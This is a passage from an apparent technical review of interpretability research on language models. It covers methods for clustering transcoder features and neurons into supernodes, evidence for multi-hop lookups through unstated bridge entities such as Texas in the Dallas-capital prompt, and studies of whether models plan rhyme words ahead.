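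Analysts also leave most of the graph out. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a public hand-made grouping uses 21 of the graph's 1,182 features. Two other hand-made groupings cover the question of which season follows spring, one in French and one in Spanish. One has a group that promotes "summer", while the other has only a general group for seasons and times of year. The graphs may differ, or the annotator may have grouped similar features differently. None of the studies discussed here measured how often two people working separately group a graph the same way, so the size of this source of error is unknown.

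### Grouping by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped units by measuring what activates them and how they affect the output. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, but the method also accepts transcoder features. For each neuron on each prompt, they computed an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. The input attributions give the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each prompt token, and the output contributions give the amount the neuron adds to the logit of each likely next token.

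To compare two neurons on a prompt, they take the cosine similarity of the input lists and that of the output lists, and set negative values to zero. If the results are a and b, the combined similarity is the harmonic mean,

2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the neurons push the output in opposite directions, b is zero and so is the score. The final similarity S is the average of this score over all prompts on which both neurons remain after pruning, or zero if there are no such prompts.

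Spectral clustering then treats the neurons as a network with links of strength S and cuts it where the links are weak. It computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give every neuron a position in a space of k dimensions, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts these positions into k groups. The researcher chooses k.

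Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with alternatives on questions about state capitals. Each cell in the table gives the result for 16 groups, then for 64. Unevenness is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are much more similar to one another than to members of other groups. The last column gives the share of pairs within a group whose effects on the output are opposite for every token measured.

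| Method | Unevenness | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, L as above | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, L without the scaling by D^(−1/2) | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| k-means directly on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

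The harmonic mean almost eliminates opposing pairs. But a silhouette score of 0.19 is low, which means many neurons lie near a boundary between groups and could have been assigned to either one.

A language model then describes each group. A second model uses the description to predict the group's attributions or contributions, and the description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. On eight groups for the Dallas question, a human expert and the language model did about equally well at describing inputs (0.78 for the human and 0.77 for the model). The model did better at describing outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the model's score came from the best of 20 attempts. People had also formed the groups beforehand, so the comparison covers only how well they were described.

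Interventions gave better evidence for the groups themselves. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to the Dallas question. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

The method suits a set of similar prompts, on which the same neurons appear repeatedly. On prompts drawn at random from a large body of text, most pairs of neurons would rarely or never appear together. Their similarity would be zero by definition, even if they did the same job on different prompts.

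### Grouping by responses to varied prompts

Birardi and Paulo get around this problem by writing extra prompts for each graph. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a cross-layer transcoder. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts, called probes, that vary them. For the Dallas question, one probe says that the capital city of Texas is Austin. The researchers record where each feature is most active on each probe, and then apply fixed rules in this order:

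- If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes and on no other word, it is a detector for that word.
- If it peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and sits in layer 7 or later, it promotes a word. The rule names it after a nearby content word, for example "Say (Austin)".
- If its activity is spread thinly over the probe, it represents a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features represent a concept that covers several related words.

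Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A single prompt isn't enough to name a feature. For example, one feature peaked on "is" in the original question, so it could have been a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", and its name under the rules was "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in eight supernodes. The completeness score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the hand-made grouping. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through grouped features, was 0.53, compared with 0.30. The automated grouping covers more of the graph, but its groups are not necessarily better, because both scores depend only on which features are grouped. Shuffling the 458 features among the eight supernodes would leave both scores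 unchanged.

A swap test is more informative. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features grouped for one state, amplified those grouped for another, and checked whether the model then gave the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, the swap worked for 40 of the other 49 states using the automated groups and for 38 using the hand-made groups. It never worked with random features or with the hand-made groups after their labels were shuffled. Swaps with the hand-made groups needed far fewer features, about 4 per attempt compared with 97 for the automated groups.

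The labels helped partly because they let the researchers steer only some of the groups, such as the state and its capital but not the city. Amplifying the most influential features as one set succeeded for 2% to 12% of states, depending on the size of the set. Sorting the same features by the automated labels and trying different combinations succeeded for 63% to 82%. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. Across all pairs of states, the success rate was 72.8% when the researchers counted the best combination and strength for each pair, but 31.4% with one fixed setting. Success also varied by subject, from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters.

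### Grouping by descriptions

Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach and asked a language model to form the groups. They also studied Gemma-2-2B, but with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini receives five pieces of text on which a feature is active, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description of the feature. It then forms groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

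They compared the result with hand-made groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model judge read the description of a group and had to pick its one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93% of the time for the automated groups, 67% for the hand-made ones and 22% for random ones. This test favours the automated groups, because the grouping model had worked from the same kind of descriptions. In the other test, the judge had to pick the five of ten text excerpts that activate members of the group. The scores were nearly equal, at 83% and 82%.

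Groups can score highly on this kind of test without revealing a computation. On about 200 additions, a language model judged that only 12 of 1,885 supernode names described a step of arithmetic. Most named a digit or symbol in the prompt, and some were irrelevant, such as one for the plus sign meaning "at least". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge found the right feature 87% of the time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a related problem in a study that sorted the activations of single neurons into clusters. Several clustering methods did about equally well when a judge had to tell the clusters apart, so the test gave little reason to prefer any of them.

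Arora and colleagues did find groups that resemble steps of arithmetic when they traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One group was active mainly when the sum was near 42 or 142, and another when it was even. The two studies used different models and units, so the grouping method may not be the only reason their results differ. But it probably matters that Arora and colleagues measured what the units do on sums, while the other study relied on descriptions drawn from general text.

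The approach of Patel and colleagues worked much better on 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about countries. To answer one, the model can first identify the state or country that contains a given city. The pipeline produced a supernode for this unstated step in 97 cases. In two others the features were present but ungrouped, and in one they were missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. The test measures how often the pipeline finds a step that the researchers expected, but not how often it would report such a step on a prompt that doesn't need one.

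### A thousand graphs of Wikipedia text

Patel and colleagues then applied the pipeline to 1,000 Wikipedia passages. No other study in this group has come as close to annotating graphs of unselected prompts. At 5 cents a graph, the grouping would cost about $50.

They found articles by searching for topics such as the Cold War or jazz in six broad areas, and added random pages. Half of the prompts are the first 8 to 15 words of a sentence, and the other half also include the sentence before it. They kept a prompt only if the model's top prediction was the actual next word and had a probability of at most 80%. They excluded targets that were function words, punctuation or fragments of words, and prompts that ended in words such as "of" or "the". They took at most five prompts from each article.

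Only a few percent of the candidates passed, so the 1,000 prompts represent moderately confident, correct predictions of content words in encyclopedia articles, not Wikipedia text in general. The pruned graphs also keep only the top features that together account for about 40% of the total influence, so weaker steps are likely to be missing.

A stronger model, GPT-5.4, rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities: a hidden intermediate concept or chain of reasoning, parallel or competing computations, abstraction beyond the words of the prompt, an unexpected mechanism, and any other interesting structure. The instructions illustrate the first four with findings from the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the unstated "Texas" in the Dallas question. Only the last quality leaves much room for a motif that nobody has described.

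Patel and colleagues found two interesting graphs among the ten that reached human review. In one, the prompt describes a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model completes it with "Fork". River features are active although the prompt never mentions water. When the model keeps generating, it writes "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that many rivers are called the North Fork of something, so river features help to predict "Fork" itself. The researchers report no intervention on this graph that could decide between the two explanations.

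The other prompt, about an award won by the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, ends with "Academy Award for Best", and the model continues with "Animated". The graph has separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and films in general, which match the most likely completions. This suggests that the model promotes several award categories at once.

Patel and colleagues report no figure for agreement between human reviewers. People found two of the rating model's ten selections interesting, which is the closest the study comes to a rate of agreement between people and the model. Nobody reviewed a random sample of the other 990 graphs, so the number of interesting graphs the model missed is unknown. Patel and colleagues also did not count how often any pattern recurred. They presented the exercise as a proof of concept, and it does show that annotating graphs at this scale is affordable.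 Others could do the counting with the released code and data, but any frequency would apply only to the few percent of prompts that passed the filters.

### How grouping can create or hide a motif

The number of groups affects the shape of the simplified graph. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. With too few groups, the Dallas and Texas features may merge, and the graph will show a direct lookup. With too many, the Texas features may form two groups, and the graph will show two converging paths. Arora and colleagues chose 64 groups for capitals, 256 for sums and 20 for a set of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) fixed the number at 5 for smaller circuits and 20 for larger ones, regardless of how many steps the computation had.

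Fixed rules for assigning features to roles can be stable and still draw too few distinctions. Moving any of the main thresholds in Birardi and Paulo's rules by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But when they clustered their measurements without using the four roles, three standard methods gave 8, 10 and 13 as the best number of clusters. The group of word detectors in particular seems to contain two different kinds of feature.

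Grouping features can create loops, even though influence in an attribution graph runs only forwards through the layers and no feature can affect itself. Suppose one supernode contains features from layers 2 and 10, and another contains a feature from layer 5. The layer 2 feature can influence the layer 5 feature, which can influence the layer 10 feature, so there appears to be feedback between the two supernodes. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues can produce such loops because it ignores layers, positions and edges when it forms groups. An analyst who finds a loop between supernodes should split them by layer before calling the loop a motif.

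Merging features with opposite effects can hide a motif. If one feature adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 2.5, a supernode containing both has a net effect of only 0.5 and looks unimportant. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating models, describes the same problem with a single feature that helps the output at one position and hurts it at another. A catalogue that includes defaults and their suppression has to show which features oppose each other, so it can't merge them.

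The harmonic mean in ADAG solves most of this problem, and Patel and colleagues told their model never to merge a group that suppresses a concept with the group for the concept itself. Probe prompting has no such safeguard, because its rules depend only on where a feature is active and not on how it affects the output. A late feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" would be named "Say (Austin)" even if it made "Austin" less likely, as one of the confidence-reducing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

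Feature splitting causes the opposite problem by spreading one concept over many features. In larger transcoders, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. A feature for Texas might become separate features for its cities, politics and sports teams. In the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo needed 458 features to fill eight supernodes, an average of 57 each. Without grouping, a simple chain would look like dozens of parallel paths.

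Splitting can also remove a step before grouping begins. Arora and colleagues discard any neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the output being explained. If an analyst applied this cut-off to transcoder features, it would keep a Texas feature that contributed 4%, but if that feature were split into ten narrower ones contributing 0.4% each, it would discard them all. Grouping first and pruning the supernodes afterwards would avoid this, but the analyst would have to group many more features.

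Labels can be unreliable even when the groups are sound. Arora and colleagues give two sets of labels for the same 64 groups. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other, so software that compares labels could treat it as a specific fact or as a general step, depending on which set it used. In the study of harmful medical advice, one group had the label "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers concluded from its behaviour that it probably supports following instructions in general.

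A label can also reflect what the researchers hoped to see. Patel and colleagues advised their model to prefer "say California" over "say a place", and told it to keep groups that represent an intermediate step of reasoning. This is sensible for making a readable graph of a question about capitals, but it makes the 97 successes less surprising. In a survey, such instructions would favour motifs with a named intermediate step. Regrouping the same graphs with neutral instructions would show how much of a motif's frequency depends on the original instructions.

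## Looking up an answer through an intermediate fact

Some prompts favour a motif in which the model reaches its answer through a fact that the prompt leaves out. In the best-studied example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate item, here Texas, the bridge entity. A model could also answer without the bridge entity, for instance if it had memorised a similar sentence during training. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph and concluded that the model does both.

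### The Dallas graph

In the graph, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups make "Austin" more likely, partly through direct effects on the output and partly through a third group that promotes "Austin" specifically. The shortcut is an edge from "Dallas" straight to this third group, which forms a feedforward loop with the longer path through the Texas group.

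The Texas supernode is a rougher grouping than the diagram suggests. Its features respond to different, fairly specific contexts related to the state, and Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because they collectively seem to represent Texas on this prompt. They put one feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas in the "Austin" group because it strongly promotes the token "Austin". An analyst who grouped features by what activates them could have put it in the Texas group, and the diagram would then not have shown part of the second hop.

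### Suppressing and swapping the steps

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to −2 times their usual activation in the original model. Without this change, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features became inactive, but the group for capitals in general stayed largely active. The model then named the capitals of other states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely active, the group for capitals became almost inactive, and the most likely answer was "Texas", at 66%. Suppressing the "state" features made little difference, and "Austin" still had a probability of 91%.

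The two inputs can be disturbed separately, and each disturbance causes a different, sensible mistake. We would not expect this if the model had memorised a single association between the whole sentence and "Austin".

The more demanding test replaces the bridge. Haiku's graph for "the capital of the state containing Oakland" has the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Lindsey and colleagues activated the California features from that graph on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with bridges from four other prompts, always setting the Texas features to −2 times their usual activation.

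| City in the other prompt | Bridge injected | Strength of injection | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three bridges that aren't US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they fit less naturally into the mechanism already active on a prompt about a state. This is plausible, but the stronger injection makes these three swaps weaker evidence. At eight times their normal activation, the features for China might promote "Beijing" whatever the question was. A good control would inject them at the same strength into a question about a state's largest city. If the model is using China as a bridge,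 it should answer "Shanghai".

### Replications in open models

The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Texas features activated first, followed by features that promote "Austin". Shortcuts again ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Birardi and Paulo provide intervention evidence by swapping states in the same model.

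Another replication used no transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that match the supernodes from Haiku. They call the match striking because both the model and the units are different, but it is less striking given that they chose the 23 by hand after the Haiku graph was published.

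Their interventions are better evidence. Changing the activation of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and "state" also mattered little in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. They chose one strength for each group, from a range of −4 to 4 times the normal activation, so the experiment shows the direction of each effect better than its usual size.

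Arora and colleagues then studied a single layer 23 neuron across all 50 questions. Its automatically generated description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By changing its activation, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. The automated pipeline in the ADAG paper gave a similar result for Dallas. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. In both models, interfering with the second hop made the bridge entity the top answer, even though the prompt never mentions it.

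These replications make it unlikely that the circuit is an artifact of one transcoder or peculiar to one company's model. However, nearly all of them concern state capitals, and a motif also has to recur across prompts with little in common. The best evidence so far that this circuit does so is that Birardi and Paulo's swaps also worked for other subjects, though with very uneven success.

### What a positive identification requires

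A graph with a plausible step in the middle isn't enough to count as a sighting. The Dallas experiments suggest three requirements.

**The intermediate is absent from the prompt.** It should also be more than another name for something in the prompt. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example of a question about the birthday of "the 17th US president". Texts introduce presidents this way so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would leave only one real hop, from Johnson to his birthday.

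**Swapping the intermediate fact changes the answer to match.** For example, replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changes the capital it gives from Austin to Sacramento. Suppression alone is a weaker test, because a model can lose the right answer for many reasons but is much less likely to produce "Sacramento" by accident.

In the California swap, the Dallas features were as active as before and the model still output "Sacramento", so the shortcut did not determine the answer. But the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. Setting the Texas features to a negative value removes their support for "Austin" and also pushes against "Austin", which could outweigh a shortcut that normally matters.

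Setting the bridge to zero is gentler, but it works only if each group contains all the neurons for one concept and no others. In the ADAG experiment, "Austin" kept about half of the probability when the group labelled "Dallas Texas" was set to zero. That remainder could come from a shortcut or from Texas neurons in other groups. Because the label covers both the city and the state, the experiment may have weakened both the shortcut and the route through Texas.

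The graph can provide a first estimate of the bridge's share. With the normalised edge weights used for pruning, the direct route contributes N(Dallas→Austin), and the route through the bridge contributes N(Dallas→Texas) × N(Texas→Austin). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct edge is 0.1 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.6. The bridge then contributes 0.3 of a total of 0.4, or three quarters. A catalogue could report this share for each recorded case, so that readers can see whether the bridge is the main route or a minor addition. Because these weights use absolute values, which hide the sign of each effect, the analyst should also check that both routes affect the answer in the same direction.

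### An unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues found another unstated intermediate fact in a medical case. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku has to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia are active even though the prompt never names it, and some of them respond most strongly to the word itself. The preeclampsia features activate features for the condition's other symptoms.

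The pregnancy features contribute most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure features, and the other findings contribute much less. Features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, are active at the same time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's output named decreased appetite, which is common in the alternative conditions, as the symptom to ask about.

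This case clearly meets the first requirement. It partly meets the third, because if the symptoms in the prompt led straight to "visual disturbances", suppressing the diagnosis should have mattered much less. It also only partly meets the second. The answer changed to one that suits another diagnosis, but that diagnosis was already active and the researchers did not inject it. Another of their medical cases could supply the features for a full swap. In that case, neck stiffness activates features for meningitis, and the model asks about a rash. If someone injected those features into the pregnancy case and the model asked about a rash, the diagnosis would have passed the same test as Texas.

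Even then, the two computations would differ. Dallas lies in one state, and that state has one capital, so each hop has a single right answer. In the medical case, several uncertain clues together support one diagnosis over another, and the diagnosis then suggests several reasonable questions. The first step is closer to weighing evidence than to looking up a fact. It seems best to treat the medical case as only loosely related, because both cases reach an answer through an unstated intermediate but only the Dallas case is a chain of lookups. Counting them together would make the motif look more common but harder to define.

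The remaining medical cases support this caution. For a patient with a sudden headache, features for bleeding around the brain lead to a question about neck stiffness, much as in the pregnancy case. For a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, the model produces a question about chest pain, but the graph is less clear. Features for heart failure get clear input from the symptoms, but those for acute coronary syndrome, which also promote "chest", get only weak input from the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

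### How often models complete both hops

Researchers have also studied, without using attribution graphs, whether models can answer such questions at all without writing out the steps. In 2023, Press and colleagues named the problem the compositionality gap: models fail on two-hop questions even when they can answer each hop separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later findings that a model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly but doesn't use it in higher layers. Timing could explain this. Information moves only forwards through the layers, so if the bridge entity appears after the layers that store the second fact, the model can no longer look that fact up.

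Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested models on questions with two to four hops and checked each hop separately. Their counts imply that even when Llama 3 8B answered every hop correctly on its own, it failed to combine them on 41% of two-hop questions, 59% of three-hop questions and 59% of four-hop questions. For the older GPT-J, the rates were 56%, 73% and 81%.

The successes are harder to interpret because some of them may be shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. For example, if Scarlett Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in that data, a model may correctly guess which country hosted the Olympics in the year she was born without working out the year.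 According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), removing direct shortcuts cuts performance by nearly a factor of three. The survey also cites evidence that models form a hidden representation of the bridge entity when they reason through both hops, which fits the Dallas graph.

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this by fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So the ability depends partly on how a model learned the facts, and results on invented facts may understate how well it can combine facts from its original training.

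Greenblatt therefore used real facts but combined them in unlikely ways, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini results may be overstated, because the model's reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to rely on the interface to show when the model had used it.

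The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 also depended on filler. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models extra positions at which to compute but no extra information. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. If the hops can take place on filler tokens, a graph may show the bridge at positions unrelated to the question. Scores also depended on how familiar the facts were. The two-hop score of Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on facts that Greenblatt judged to be better known. The facts linking Dallas, Texas and Austin are extremely well known, so the standard example probably shows the motif at its most reliable.

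Longer chains may not simply repeat the Dallas pattern. Liu and colleagues copied internal states from one prompt into another and let the model continue the text, to see which entities each state encoded. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the position of the starting entity. They did not see this reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that the model first recalls many associated facts at once, then selects among them. An early trace of the answer doesn't prove that the model relied on it, but software that detects the motif only when bridges appear in order could miss many longer chains.

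### What is known about ordinary text

These success rates all come from questions written to require an intermediate fact, as do the 97 graphs in 100 in which Patel and colleagues' pipeline recovered one. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" uses several internal steps, but their case studies can't show how often it does. Nobody seems to have counted this motif in unselected prompts.

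Indirect evidence comes from how models learn. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the other three was born. Nearly every model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, and the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached only about 50%. When a prompt stated the year directly, all of them scored at least 99%.

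If this kind of two-step lookup often helped predict ordinary text, models would presumably learn it sooner. But the result is little evidence about the Dallas motif, because Allen-Zhu's test puts both facts and the bridge in the prompt, so the model has to find them with attention instead of recalling them from its weights. Gemma-2-2B, which has far fewer than 8 billion parameters, answers the Dallas question correctly. A catalogue should list the two kinds of lookup separately, and graphs with frozen attention would omit much of the kind Allen-Zhu tested.

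Academic citations provide a more direct hint. While examining texts that activate one of Haiku's addition features, Lindsey and colleagues found a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year, 1995. Calculating the year by addition requires the journal's approximate founding date, which the text doesn't give. The graph contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, and these combine with the features for adding 36. When the researchers swapped an addition feature, the predicted year changed as expected, but they didn't swap the founding year, so the second requirement remains untested. They describe such citations as relatively common in the datasets they used, though a search limited to questions about places and people would miss them.

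## Planning ahead

In the Dallas example, the model uses an unstated fact to choose its next token. Lindsey and colleagues also found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for words that it would output only several tokens later. In their main example, the prompt gives the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could improvise such a line, with the rhyme affecting only the last word, or it could plan by selecting "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. There is good evidence that Haiku planned in this couplet. The evidence for smaller open models is mixed, and its interpretation depends heavily on how strictly one defines planning.

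### Rabbit and habit

The line break after "grab it" is a separate token, and an important part of the graph for "rabbit" passes through that token. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhyming sounds, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model writes any of the second line. The "rabbit" features have positive edges to features at the end of the second line, which promote the token "rabbit".

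To find out where the candidates matter, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, testing one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The candidate features are active only there, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. But injecting "green" doesn't depend on which features are already active, so its failure at every other token is evidence that the position matters.

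The candidate rhyme words also affect the words leading up to them. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features activate comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the rest of the line leads up to that word. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to its ending, but after one about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word doesn't follow naturally. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much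 as for the word.

The injections show that Haiku can use a feature for a planned word, but they don't show that it usually has one. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and it is unclear whether Haiku had them in the other half.

### Two conditions and a rival explanation

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. After reading n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some later token or concept t, and this representation must

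- cause the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning);
- cause it to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that make t fit (backward planning).

Both conditions are causal, so representing the later word in advance isn't enough to meet them. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from outputting "Austin". But the model would output "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation meets only the forward condition.

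The alternative explanation is that the model improvises and merely carries information that becomes useful later. To rhyme two lines, an improvising model still needs the sound of the first line's ending when it reaches the end of the second, and it can get that sound through attention. Several experiments that seem to show planning would therefore give the same result if the model were improvising.

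| Experiment | Expected if the model plans | Expected if it improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the later word from earlier activations | Often succeeds | Can also succeed |
| Change how the model represents the sound that ends the first line | The rhyme changes | The rhyme also changes |
| Change a candidate word before the second line begins | The last word changes to match | The last word stays the same |
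| Check whether the altered line suits the new ending better than the original line does | It does | It does not |

Hanna and Ameisen showed that the first experiment can mislead. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could often predict the animal from those at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in all layers but the first. They then replaced every activation at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either, since "A small, curious" can introduce a fox or almost any other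 small animal.

### How the result changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it, "accountant". The dataset contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an".

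All five models usually gave "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never switched to "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number. The 8-billion-parameter model already made no mistakes on this task, while smaller ones wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had the right number but did not use it to choose the verb.

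In the graph for "an", features for accountants activate features that promote "an". When the researchers set the accountant features to zero, the correct article became less likely. When they multiplied those features by five in cases the model had got wrong, the correct article became more likely. Both effects appeared almost only where the correct article was "an". Since "a" is much more common in English, a model can usually get "a" right without looking ahead.

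The accountant features promote "an" mostly through the features that promote the article. They could also promote it directly, because the two words often occur together, so Hanna and Ameisen changed the accountant features while freezing all others. The effect became much weaker. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have the same mechanism, but when they fail, far fewer features for the coming word are active than when they succeed.

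Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. Its graphs show little preparation for the rhyme at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line and bring its rhyming sound forward. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet, the two largest models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered lines suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. These models therefore met the forward condition but showed no clear sign of meeting the backward one.

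Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they describe planning as universal among the 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of features, they used a steering vector, the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. An improvising model would also change its rhyme, because the vector alters the sound it has to match.

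The regeneration test is better evidence. It removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme, but in every model the replacement belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme, the replacement matched that rhyme about as often. So the earlier words in the second line favour the rhyming ending to some extent.

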